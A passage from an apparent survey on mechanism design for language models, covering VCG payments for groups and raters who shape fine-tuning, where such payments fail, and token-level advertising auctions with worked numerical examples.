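| 3, 1, 4 | Twice its own scores minus the others' | 2.66 | 3.70 | −1.04 |
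| 2, 3, 1 (mixed) | Honest | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 2, 3, 1 (mixed) | Size × 1.5 | 1.51 | 1.12 | 0.39 |

The amount a group loses by exaggerating its size varies widely between games. In the game with group sizes 4, 5 and 3, the first group loses a lot by reporting double its size. In the game with sizes 3, 2 and 1, it loses only 0.07 by reporting 50% more members than it has, and a modest error in the payment could cancel that loss.

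A group generally loses little by lying slightly about its preferences. In the 100,000 random games, a group that moved 0.001 of its score from its least-liked answer to its favourite raised its value by about 0.001 before payment, but reduced its net gain by only 0.00001 after payment. Moving 0.1 raised its value by 0.018 and reduced its net gain by 0.006. Because net gain is nearly flat around the honest report, small errors do the group little harm, but the payment also does little to deter slight exaggeration.

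These experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The proof holds for any fixed set of candidate models, and the Llama-2 games used the same set of blended models whatever the first group reported. A provider with new clients would have to train the models it blends on the reported preferences, so a misreport could change which models are available as well as which one is chosen. In the three-group simulations, each net gain equals the total value for all groups minus the most that the other two could have reached alone. Ordinary VCG payments would give the same figures, so the penalty had no visible effect.

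### Charging raters for probabilistic opinions

Few raters could provide a complete reward model. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead ask raters to divide 100% among the candidate answers to each question, according to how much they like each one. A rater who slightly prefers the first of two answers might report (0.6, 0.4).

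The provider picks the distribution $p$ with the smallest total distance from the reports $P_j$. It then charges rater $i$ for the extra distance that their presence imposes on everyone else:

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p)-\min_q\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,q)$$

A rater's utility is the negative of the distance between their true opinion and the pooled distribution, minus this cost. The VCG proof also applies here, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy and the pooled distribution maximises social welfare.

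The choice of distance determines the pooling rule. The best pool is the plain average if the provider measures the KL divergence from each report to the pooled distribution, and a normalised geometric mean if it measures in the opposite direction. Park and colleagues also give a family of distances that produce other power means of the reports, some of which put more weight on the least favourable opinion.

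Suppose two raters each report (0.2, 0.8), a third believes (0.6, 0.4), and the provider averages the three reports. If the third rater reports honestly, the average is (0.33, 0.67). That is a distance of 0.148 from the rater's belief, and the rater pays 0.087, for a total loss of 0.236. Reporting (1, 0) would move the average to (0.47, 0.53) and cut the distance to 0.036, but the payment would rise to 0.310 and the total loss to 0.346.

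This scheme takes far less computation than the one for groups, because the provider calculates bills from a handful of probabilities without retraining a model. Its guarantee is narrower, covering only the pooled opinion on each question. The provider then uses that opinion as training data, so a rater who cares about how the finished model answers other questions may still have a reason to lie. The scheme also assumes that one unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to every rater.

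It is also unclear who would pay. Raters are normally paid for their work, but here each owes a charge of zero or more. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a company could build it into personalised payments. Deducting the charge from a flat wage would preserve the incentive. Their experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, tested personalised and aggregated reward models but not the charges.

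### Later work on payments

Comparisons are easier for people to give than probabilities or whole reward models. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) shows how a planner can base VCG payments on comparisons alone. The planner allocates resources among participants who have private costs. It asks each participant $K$ questions like "would you prefer this allocation or that one?", chosen to be as informative as possible. It estimates each participant's costs only from that participant's answers, then uses the estimates to compute the allocation and the payments.

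With high probability, the most a participant can gain by answering falsely shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of questions per person, so halving this bound takes about four times as many questions. An honest participant may lose by taking part, but by no more than the same bound. The bound also grows with the number of features that describe an allocation. With $d$ features, the theorem requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ questions per person, or more than 210 for 20 features.

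Landolt and colleagues tried the method in a numerical study of electricity markets, where households say which changes to their energy use they would rather accept. They assume that costs are a linear function of known features and that the planner knows how consistently each participant chooses, which lets the planner convert choice percentages into amounts of money. Applying the method to fine-tuning would require both new data and a comparable conversion for raters of language models. Nobody has such a conversion, and raters' consistency may reveal little about how much they care.

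Other payment schemes buy feedback instead of charging for influence. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) uses a VCG auction to buy preference data from competing providers, aiming to get good data on a limited budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older peer-prediction methods, which pay people for truthful subjective reports that nobody can check against a known truth. Buying feedback suits hired raters who have little stake in the model. Hospitals that will use the model have a stake in how it behaves, and paying them for good data does not by itself remove their reason to distort their feedback.

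Recent research has also looked for ways to avoid payments. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups the work of Sun and colleagues with a study by Hao and Duan (2025) among mechanisms that deal with truthful reporting and the weighting of participants. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each rater's weight over repeated rounds instead of using money, because settling a payment with every phone user after every query would cost too much. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) has objectives compete when the model answers rather than during training. It models each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a player that chooses how strongly to push the model at each step. A cap set by the objective's reward and a user-specified weight limits this push, so the user's weights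 restrict each objective's influence in place of payments.

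## Where payment rules become costly or fail

Calculating the payments that keep groups honest requires training extra models that nobody will use. To bill ten hospitals exactly, a provider has to train the shared model and then ten more, each leaving out one hospital. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a proposal for advertising inside a model's answers, has a similar problem on every query, because exact payments from $n$ advertisers require $n+1$ sums over all possible answers.

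### Cheaper ways to compute the bills

One of the two shortcuts that Sun and colleagues suggest is to reuse checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during the main training run. To calculate each group's bill, the provider picks the checkpoint that is best for the other groups and uses it in place of a retrained model. This needs no extra training, and no bill can be negative because the final model is itself one of the checkpoints. But a group's report affects which checkpoints exist, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

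The earlier two-group example suggests that a group could exploit this dependence, although Sun and colleagues expect it to be too complex to exploit in practice. Group 1 has two members who want answer A, and group 2 has one member who wants B. If training moves the probability of A steadily from 0.5 to 0.731, the last checkpoint is the best one for group 1, so group 2 pays nothing and gains 0.269. If group 2 claims two members, the model stays at 0.5, and group 2 still pays nothing but gains 0.5. Under the exact payment, the same lie would cut its net gain from 0.186 to 0.066.

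The other shortcut is to train a separate model without each group but stop each run early. Each run uses only the other groups' reports, so honesty remains optimal. However, bills can now be negative, because a half-trained model may be worse for the other groups than the final one. If the provider stops the run without group 2 when A reaches 0.6, it owes 0.171 to group 2 instead of collecting 0.083. The provider could also skip the extra runs and use the reference model for comparison. Group 1 would then pay 0.342 and group 2 would receive 0.351, leaving the provider 0.009 short.

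Early stopping is usually safer because a provider can detect a subsidy in its accounts but not a misreport. The uniqueness result described earlier implies that any shortcut that keeps every guarantee must come close to the exact payment for some reports.

Sampling is another way to save computation. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) combines predictions from 5 to 20 agents on network-intrusion data. Leaving out one randomly chosen agent, instead of each in turn, changed the false-negative measure by less than 0.005 on average. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether an agent could gain by lying.

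### When training misses the best model

VCG payments keep participants honest because the provider maximises the same total that each of them wants maximised. If the provider's method only approximates the maximum, a participant may gain by misreporting in a way that leads the method to a better outcome.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) illustrates how a payment rule can fail with a single-item auction that gives the item to the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice can do better by bidding just below Bob, which gives Bob a reason to bid below Alice, and so on. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and Carol, who values the item least, sometimes wins.

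Undertraining has a similar effect on fine-tuning. In the two-group example, suppose training covers only half the distance to the best model, measured in log-odds. With honest reports, the model then outputs A with probability 0.622 instead of 0.731. Claiming three members raises the probability to 0.731 and increases group 1's net gain by 0.028. This is the most group 1 could gain by lying, because the gain from a lie is at most the amount by which honest training falls short of the best possible objective. A provider training a real language model doesn't know how large that shortfall is.

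Nisan and Ronen prove that the problem is nearly universal in combinatorial auctions, where bidders compete for bundles of items. Unless the allocation is exactly optimal, VCG payments can ensure truthful bidding only if the auction sometimes withholds an item from the only bidder who wants it. To keep bidding truthful, the designer can essentially only restrict the possible outcomes in advance and then optimise exactly among them. The result extends to affine maximizers, the family that includes Sun and colleagues' payment.

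For fine-tuning, this suggests a fixed menu. The provider trains, say, twenty candidate models before asking for reports, then compares them exactly and picks the best. It can also find the best model with each group left out in turn without retraining, because it can reuse the same twenty sets of scores. The drawback is that the menu may not include a model that suits the groups well. *Inference Auctions* (2026) applies the same principle to users who bid for priority on a model server. It maximises welfare over a fixed set of schedules and computes the payments from stored sums, instead of working out a new schedule with each user left out.

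Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism. Each participant submits its preferences and an appeal, which is a procedure that suggests other inputs for the algorithm to try. The mechanism keeps whichever result scores best on the declared preferences. A participant who suspects that a lie would help can report honestly and use the appeal to test the lie. In fine-tuning, however, each appeal could require another training run.

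Other researchers have replaced the VCG payment. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies parties that train a joint model on their own data. Finding the best contributions is computationally hard, so the planner compensates each party for what it contributes, a rule that stays strategyproof when the planner only approximates the best contributions. This works because the planner can measure contributed data, which nobody can do with a stated preference. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) uses a different payment that also stays strategyproof under approximation.

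### Objectives that no payment can support

Some providers may want to maximise the worst-off group's value or Nash welfare, which is the product of all groups' values. Neither objective is a sum, so the payment described earlier doesn't apply. Sun and colleagues use Rochet's cyclic monotonicity condition to check whether some other payment could work.

Fix the other groups' reports and consider two possible sets of preferences for one group, $s$ and $t$. They lead to models $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$. The condition requires

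$$v_s(\pi_s)+v_t(\pi_t)\ \ge\ v_s(\pi_t)+v_t(\pi_s)$$

In other words, swapping the two models must not raise the combined value. For example, suppose a heart centre values version A of a model at 40 and version B at 60. A children's hospital may have either mild or strong preferences:

| Children's hospital | Value of A | Value of B | Worst-off rule picks | Nash welfare picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
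| Mild | 20 | 10 | A (20 against 10) | A (800 against 600) |
| Strong | 100 | 70 | B (40 against 60) | B (4,000 against 4,200) |

Both rules give A to the mild type and B to the strong type, for a combined value of 20 + 70 = 90. Swapping the versions gives 10 + 100 = 110, so the condition fails. The strong type will pretend to be mild unless A costs at least 30 more than B, but the mild type will pretend to be strong if A costs over 10 more than B, so no prices can keep both types truthful.

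The full condition covers loops of reports of any length. From one report to the next, the price may rise by no more than the extra value the new type gets from its own model rather than from the previous report's model. Price changes around a loop cancel out, so these limits must add up to at least zero. If they do for every loop, suitable prices exist. A single failing pair rules out every payment rule, but Sun and colleagues note that checking all loops is hard, and they leave a simpler test to future work.

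A designer who wants to protect small groups can instead give them extra weight in a sum. Honest reporting remains optimal if the weights don't depend on anyone's report and the payments account for them.

### Why the payments do not balance

Groups that share a model might want their payments to add up to zero, or to exactly the training bill. But if participants may hold any preferences, only VCG-type payments can combine honesty with the best outcome, and none of these payments always balances. Green and Laffont proved this in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977), as *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* recounts.

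To see why, write each payment as a term $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports, minus the others' value for the outcome. With $n$ participants, the payments add up to

$$\sum_i p_i=\sum_i h_i-(n-1)\,W^*$$

where $W^*$ is the highest total welfare. For the sum to be zero whatever people report, $W^*$ must split into terms that each leave out one participant. Suppose two clinics decide whether to replace a model, and each values the change at anywhere from −2 to 3. They replace it if the total is positive. If clinic 2 reports −2, raising clinic 1's report from −2 to 3 increases $W^*$ from 0 to 1. If clinic 2 reports 3, the same change increases it from 1 to 6. Clinic 1's effect depends on clinic 2's report, so $W^*$ can't split into one term for each clinic.

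Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, describe an exception for three or more participants whose values are quadratic in the amount of a public good. Welfare then contains products of at most two participants' parameters, so each product can go in the term $h_i$ of a participant it doesn't involve. Similar arithmetic lets payments balance between two groups that fine-tune with a chi-squared penalty. With penalty strength 1, the model in the two-group example gives A with probability 0.625. If the provider uses the reference model for comparison, group 1 pays 0.1875 and group 2 receives the same amount. These payments cancel for any reports that leave every answer with a positive probability, but they raise nothing toward the cost of training.

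Refunding a surplus can destroy the incentive to report truthfully. In the earlier three-hospital example, the heart centre paid 25 for version A. If the provider splits that money equally among the three hospitals, the children's hospital can gain by reporting 50 for version B instead of 40. Version A still wins, but the heart centre's payment rises to 35 and the children's hospital's refund rises by 3.3. A refund preserves the incentive only if the recipient's report can't affect it. The provider could ignore one randomly chosen hospital's preferences and give that hospital the surplus, but the chosen model may then be wrong for the group. If the provider keeps the surplus, it profits from disagreement among its clients.

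A balanced budget is possible under the weaker, Bayesian version of honesty. Hellwig (2021) studies a mechanism that achieves this along with the best outcome, but it depends on getting participants' beliefs right. Hellwig also shows that the VCG surplus shrinks toward zero as the number of participants grows, so the problem is more serious for five hospitals than for five thousand raters. For distributed training, *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes that agents pay one another in pairs, so the payments always add up to zero.

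### Collusion and false identities

Strategyproofness protects against one participant lying alone, but not against several lying together. Suppose two clinics each value version B at 10 more than version A, and a large hospital values A at 40 more than B. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 40 to 20. If each clinic instead claims to value B at 50 more, B wins by 100 to 40. Neither clinic pays, because B would still have won by 50 to 40 without that clinic's report. Each clinic gains 10 and the hospital loses 40.

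Laffont and Maskin prove that when preferences vary smoothly, no mechanism that always picks the best outcome can prevent such deals, even if only one pair of participants can collude. They also report an earlier finding that small coalitions rarely gain much per member in a large population, but this doesn't protect a mechanism whose participants are a few hospitals in one city. Sealed reports help somewhat, because a clinic that keeps to the deal must pay 30 for a gain of 10 if its partner secretly reports honestly.

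A participant can also collude with itself by registering under several names. The table shows what happens if group 1 in the two-group example registers as several one-member groups:

| Group 1 registers as | Probability of A | True value | Total payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of two | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| Two groups of one | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.222 | 1.240 |
| Three groups of one | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.201 | 1.560 |
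| Four groups of one | 0.953 | 1.905 | 0.124 | 1.781 |

A group that splits in two cuts its total payment by more than half without lying about its preferences or total size. Each half pays only for the change it makes after the other half has already moved the model. If the group then adds invented members, it gets more influence for less money, whereas claiming four members under one name would have cost 1.075.

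A registration fee of 0.29 per group would make every extra name in this example unprofitable, but it would also drive away honest group 2, which gains only 0.186. Checking identities is a better defence. A provider can require a contract with a legal entity and bill affiliated hospitals as one group, although anonymous raters are harder to check.

### Budgets and the value of money

Quasi-linear utility also leaves out budgets. Sinn (1986) points out that a VCG payment ignores a person's budget and may bankrupt them. Suppose group 1 has only 0.3 to spend. An honest report would cost it 0.462, so it has to claim one member instead, which costs 0.120. If the provider caps the bill at 0.3, the group gains by exaggerating, because claiming four members would cost no more than claiming two and would bring 0.443 more value.

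Sinn also points out that if the amount someone would pay for an outcome depends on how much money they have left, they can't work out their own preferences without knowing the bill, which depends on what others report. A small clinic might value a specialised model at $50,000 if the payment is small, but at much less if the payment would force it to cut staff, so it has no single honest figure to report.

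Both problems shrink when payments are small relative to participants' means. A stronger KL penalty reduces payments by limiting everyone's influence. Raising its strength from 1 to 5 cuts group 1's payment from 0.462 to 0.100 but lowers the probability of A from 73% to 55%, so the groups get less of the adaptation they are paying for.

### When AI agents report for participants

A hospital might delegate its report to an AI agent, whose stated preferences can change with its instructions. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that VCG fails for such agents because some combination of prompts always makes lying profitable. The proof doesn't establish this because its payment formula has the wrong sign, so an agent that harms the others pays less. Under the standard formula, the agent's payment rises by the amount of the harm, and the lie described in the proof loses money.

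A hospital's agent may report a low value for a cardiology model if told to cut costs and a high value if told to improve care. VCG can make it optimal for the agent to report either valuation faithfully, but it can't determine which one the hospital holds.

Guo's measurements suggest that such reversals were uncommon. Across four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the estimated rate of prompt-induced reversals was between 0.015 and 0.031. More often, at rates of 0.112 to 0.193, the models failed to choose the best move even when it required planning only two steps ahead. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise found that whether agents bid truthfully in a sealed VCG auction depended on the model.

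A hospital can reduce both risks by asking its agent for the same valuation under several wordings of the instructions and having a person approve the final report. The provider can't do this for the hospital, because it sees only the report and can't tell a badly instructed agent from an unusual client.

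## Auctioning influence one token at a time

A provider that lets participants influence individual answers can't train a model for each query, let alone an extra one for each participant it bills. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a token auction that needs no training. Each participant supplies a trained language model and one bid. For each token, the auctioneer mixes the models' next-token distributions according to the bids, draws a token from the mix and charges the participants.

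Suppose an airline and a beach resort both want to advertise Hawaii in the same ad space. An ordinary auction would give the whole space to the higher bidder. But a language model can write one sentence that promotes both, and their bids can determine how prominent each is. Novikov lists the token auction as one of three lines of work on mechanisms for language models since 2023, and *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) uses it as a starting point for auctions over generated images.

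### Preferences without values

Most auction theory assumes that bidders can put a value on every outcome. A language model provides only the next-token distribution its owner would like best, not a measure of how much the owner would dislike a different one. Dütting and colleagues argue that asking for a value for every possible distribution is unrealistic, because working out those values is harder than the task language models are trained for.

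They therefore assume only the comparisons that seem obvious. Suppose a participant's preferred distribution over two tokens is (0.6, 0.4). The participant should prefer (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both give the first token too much weight and (0.7, 0.3) does so by less. But it's unclear how the participant would rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2), because (0.5, 0.5) is closer to the preferred distribution while (0.8, 0.2) gives more weight to the token the participant likes better.

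Formally, a participant with preferred distribution $p_i$ robustly prefers $q$ to $q'$ if, for every token $t$,

$$|q(t)-p_i(t)|\le|q'(t)-p_i(t)|\quad\text{and}\quad (q(t)-p_i(t))(q'(t)-p_i(t))\ge 0$$

The first condition means that $q$ is at least as close as $q'$ on every token, and the second that $q$ and $q'$ don't miss in opposite directions. This is only a partial order, since it leaves many pairs unranked. But any result based on it holds for every participant whose full preferences agree with these rankings, however they rank the other pairs.

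### What a higher bid should do

Dütting and colleagues set two conditions that they consider minimal for a token auction:

- **Payment monotonicity:** of two bids by the same participant, one costs at least as much as the other if and only if it produces a mix that the participant likes at least as much.
- **Consistent aggregation:** if one bid gives a participant a strictly better mix than another for some bids by the others, it never gives a worse mix for any other bids by them.

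The first condition prevents a participant from getting a better mix for less money by changing its bid. The second means it doesn't have to guess the other bids to know whether raising its own would help.

Their main theorem shows that any mechanism with both properties is equivalent to one with monotone aggregation, where raising a bid never moves the mix away from the bidder's preferred distribution. Two mechanisms are equivalent if relabelling the bids turns one into the other, with the same mixes and payments. For example, an auctioneer might treat 1 as "first priority" and 2 as "second priority", so that lower numbers bring more influence. Reversing the labels makes this rule monotone.

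The proof starts from the fact that any two payments can be compared. Payment monotonicity then implies that a participant can rank all the mixes it can reach by changing its bid. Consistency keeps this ranking the same whatever the others bid, so the auctioneer can relabel the bids in that order.

The original proof covers only bids that are rational numbers, because it assigns the new labels by going through a list of all possible bids, and no list can contain all the real numbers. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Google's Gemini model, with human guidance, extended the theorem to all non-negative bids. The extension assumes a finite set of tokens, continuous preferences, and no participant who is indifferent between two different mixes. Robust preferences meet these assumptions, but a participant who judges mixes by their KL divergence from its own model may well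 be indifferent between two of them, and the auctioneer would then need a consistent way to break ties.

Neither condition makes the auction strategyproof. They ensure that a participant who pays more gets a better mix, but they don't determine how much a participant should bid.

### Two ways to mix the models

Dütting and colleagues derive two mixing rules by asking what the auctioneer would get if it could train a joint model. In the first case, each participant has trained its model to imitate its own collection of texts. The auctioneer pools the collections, weights each by its owner's bid, and trains one model on the result. This amounts to choosing $q$ to minimise

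$$\sum_i b_i\sum_t p_i(t)\log\frac{p_i(t)}{q(t)}$$

The only part that depends on $q$ is $-\sum_t\big(\sum_i b_ip_i(t)\big)\log q(t)$, which is lowest when $q$ is proportional to the sum in brackets. With $B=\sum_i b_i$, the best mix is therefore the average weighted by bids:

$$q(t)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i b_i\,p_i(t)$$

Linear mixing is monotone because raising a bid moves every token's probability in a straight line towards the bidder's preferred value.

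In the second case, all participants start from the same reference model and fine-tune it with their own reward and a KL penalty. By the exact solution given at the start, participant $i$'s model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Training on the bid-weighted average of the rewards gives a model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big(\sum_i b_ir_i/(B\beta)\big)$. Since the weights $b_i/B$ add up to 1, this equals the product of the participants' models, each raised to the power of its weight and then rescaled by a constant $C$:

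$$q(t)=\frac{1}{C}\prod_i p_i(t)^{b_i/B}$$

This is log-linear mixing. The two rules are weighted versions of the average and the geometric mean that Park and colleagues use to pool raters' opinions.

Log-linear mixing is not monotone under robust preferences. In the counterexample, there are three tokens, and participant 1 prefers the distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) while participant 2 prefers (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If participant 1 bids nothing, the mix is participant 2's distribution, and the first token has probability 0.5, which both participants want. If participant 1 raises its bid to match participant 2's, the mix becomes (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). The probabilities of the second and third tokens are now closer to what participant 1 wants, but the probability of the first has moved away from 0.5. Raising the bid further brings it back towards 0.5.

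The participant may not mind, because the KL divergence from the mix to its preferred distribution falls from 0.42 to 0.11 as it raises its bid from zero to match the other participant's. Log-linear mixing is thus a reasonable choice if participants judge mixes by this divergence. However, it fails the stricter test of moving every token's probability in the right direction, and the payment rule that Dütting and colleagues propose relies on that.

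### Paying the critical bid

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Finding an equivalent here starts with holding the other bids fixed and dividing the tokens into two groups for one participant. A token is undersampled if its probability when the participant bids zero is no higher than the participant wants, and oversampled otherwise. Under a monotone rule, raising the bid can only shift probability from oversampled tokens to undersampled ones.

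Stable sampling turns this shift into a series of yes-or-no outcomes. The auctioneer first draws a random number that doesn't depend on the bids. Each value of that number has an oversampled token, an undersampled token and a threshold. The participant gets the oversampled token if its bid is below the threshold and the undersampled one otherwise. Dütting and colleagues prove that every monotone rule can be carried out this way for any one participant. If the bid reaches the threshold, the participant pays the threshold. It pays nothing if it gets the oversampled token, or if it would have got the same token by bidding zero.

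The payment therefore equals the length of the range of lower bids that would have produced a worse token. Averaging over the random number gives the expected payment. If $S(x)$ is the total probability of the undersampled tokens when the participant bids $x$, then

$$z_i(b_i)=\int_0^{b_i}\big[S(b_i)-S(x)\big]\,dx=\frac12\int_0^{b_i}\Big[\|q(x)-p_i\|_1-\|q(b_i)-p_i\|_1\Big]\,dx$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all tokens. The participant pays for the distance by which its bid moves the mix towards its preferred distribution.

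Suppose participants 1 and 2 prefer distributions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) over tokens A and B, and they bid 2 and 1. Linear mixing gives

$$\frac{2\times(0.8,\,0.2)+1\times(0.2,\,0.8)}{3}=(0.6,\,0.4)$$

If participant 1 had bid $x$, the probability of A would have been $0.8-0.6/(1+x)$. Its expected payment per token is therefore

$$\int_0^2\left(\frac{0.6}{1+x}-0.2\right)dx=0.6\left(\ln 3-\frac23\right)\approx 0.26$$

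Participant 2 pays about 0.09. In stable sampling, the auctioneer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the draw is below 0.2, participant 1 gets A for free, and if it is above 0.8, participant 1 can't get A with any bid. At a draw of 0.5, participant 1 needs to bid at least 1 to get A. Its bid is higher than that, so it gets A and pays 1. At a draw of 0.7, it would need to bid 5, which is more than it bid, so it gets B and pays nothing.

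Suppose also that participant 1 gains 2 each time A appears instead of B, as long as A's probability stays below the 80% it wants. The table shows how it fares with different bids:

| Participant 1's bid | Probability of A | Expected payment | Net gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

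The best bid is 2, which is what the token is worth to the participant. Bidding the token's worth is best, whatever the others bid, for any participant that gains a fixed amount each time an undersampled token replaces an oversampled one. A participant whose gain shrinks as the mix approaches its preferred distribution has no single value to bid, and would have to work out its best bid from the others' bids and models.

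These payments take little computation because the auctioneer already has every model's distribution for the next token and can work out the mix at any lower bid without running a model again. It could also skip stable sampling and charge participant 1 a fixed 0.43 whenever A appears, which gives the same average payment. Soumalias and colleagues count one model call per participant for each token, or 200 calls for a 100-token text with two participants. Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, auctions influence over whole answers. It would need 2,060 calls for the same text with 20 candidate answers, although it can process the candidates in parallel.

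Stable sampling works for each participant separately but not always for all of them at once. Suppose two participants both want tokens 3 and 4, and without bids the text would get token 1 or 2. The first bid replaces one unwanted token with token 3, and the second replaces the other with token 4. If participant 1's bid removes token 1 and participant 2's removes token 2, then a draw that would have given token 1 must give token 3 when participant 1 bids first and token 4 when participant 2 does. No fixed assignment of draws to tokens satisfies both requirements. The auctioneer can still charge the right amounts on average, but it can't always give every participant a consistent explanation of which token their bid changed.

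With linear mixing, a lone bidder gets its preferred distribution for any positive bid and pays nothing. The auctioneer could earn revenue in this case by entering its own model with a fixed bid. If participant 2 in the example were the auctioneer's model, participant 1 would still pay 0.26 per token.

### The Hawaii demonstrations

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated both mixing rules on a modified version of Google's Bard, a 2023 chatbot, that exposed its token probabilities. They created the participants' models by giving the same base model different prompts, so that they didn't have to run several large models. One prompt asked for an advert for a flight with Alpha Airlines and the other for a holiday at the Beta Resort, both fictitious. They then varied Alpha's share of the total bids and printed one advert for each setting:

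| Alpha's share of the bids | Linear mixing | Log-linear mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha | Alpha |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | Both | Alpha |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | Both | Both |
| 0.4 | Both | Beta |
| 0 to 0.25 | Beta | Beta |

Linear mixing thus produced joint adverts over a much wider range of bids. This may be partly due to the prompts, which described both models as experts at combining two adverts. Some adverts promised a week's stay for $1,000 or 20% off all flights, although the prompts mentioned no offers.

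In a second demonstration, the Beta Resort competed with the Gamma Hotel. Most adverts named only one of them, but linear mixing produced a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" when Gamma had half the bids and a nonexistent "Beta Hotel" when Gamma had 45%. At 40%, the advert named the Gamma Hotel again. Log-linear mixing switched cleanly from Gamma to Beta when Gamma's share fell from 50% to 45%. Dütting and colleagues expect that further training for the task would remove the nonexistent names.

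The difference between the rules is probably systematic, though. Linear mixing has the better incentives but is more likely to garble a brand name. It works as if the auctioneer drew one model at random for each token, so one model can start a name and the other finish it. Suppose the text so far ends in "Gamma". Gamma's model gives "Hotel" 99% and "Resort" 1%, while Beta's gives "Hotel" 40% and "Resort" 60%. With equal bids, linear mixing writes "Resort" about 30% of the time. Log-linear mixing does so only 11% of the time, because a token that has a very low probability under one model also gets a low probability in the mix.

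These adverts are early examples from a model that is weak by current standards. They illustrate only the mixing, since nobody in the demonstrations bid strategically or paid for the result.

### Paying for text that turns against the bidder

Soumalias and colleagues object that an advertiser may pay for the start of a sentence and then lose the part that matters. In their example, an advertiser wins every token of a sentence recommending the cheapest flights to Hawaii up to "book via", and then a rival's brand name follows. A single "not" could do similar damage. Economists call this the exposure problem, which arises when bidders pay separately for items that are valuable only together.

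The critical-bid payment weakens the objection in the first example. If both airlines' models would have written the same opening words, neither airline pays for them, because neither bid changed them. Most of the payment is then for the brand name itself. The objection is stronger when the participants disagree earlier, for instance over whether the sentence should be about flights or hotels.

Advertisers can waste much of their spending on invented names. In an extreme case, Gamma's model always writes "Gamma" and then "Hotel", Beta's always writes "Beta" and then "Resort", and neither adjusts to what the other has written. If both bid 1, half of all adverts contain an invented name. Gamma pays 0.39 each time one of its words appears, so on average half of its spending goes on hotels that don't exist. The auction still meets both of the conditions above at every token, but those conditions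 only ensure that a higher bid improves the next token, not the finished text.

One response is to auction longer pieces of text. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment, which may be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, keep the token as the unit but make the auction remember what it has already written. In their mechanism, LAMA, only one advertiser wins in the end, for example by having its brand name turned into a link. Each advertiser reports how much every possible next token would be worth to it, taking into account how the text could continue and the KL penalty. The auctioneer then repeats four steps:

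1. It draws an advertiser according to the current odds of winning.
2. It draws the next token from the distribution that this advertiser's reports imply.
3. It updates the odds by Bayes' rule, so that advertisers who would have been likely to write that token gain.
4. It charges each advertiser the change in its chance of winning multiplied by its reported value.

The charge can be negative. If this product rises from 2 to 4 after one token and falls to 0.9 after the next, the advertiser owes 2 and then gets 3.1 back. When the text is finished, the auctioneer draws the winner at random according to the final odds. In the practical version, only the winner pays, and the auctioneer scales up its bill to keep expected payments the same. An honest winner never pays more than the opportunity is worth to it.

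Advertisers might still wait for a favourable point in the text and then exaggerate their values. LAMA prevents this by requiring each new set of an advertiser's reports to average, after accounting for the KL penalty, to the value it has already reported for the text so far. Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then optimal at every point in the text. With $n$ advertisers, welfare is at most $\beta\log n$ below that of the best possible choice of text and winner.

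Updating the odds also solves the problem of invented names. Once the text contains "Gamma", Beta's odds fall sharply and Gamma's model almost certainly writes the next word. The formula in the proof implies that the probability of any given text and winner equals the winner's initial odds multiplied by the probability that its model writes that text. LAMA therefore produces the same texts and winners, with the same probabilities, as a lottery that picks one advertiser at the start and uses only that advertiser's model to write the text. This fixes the exposure problem by removing the blending that made a joint advert for the airline and the resort possible.

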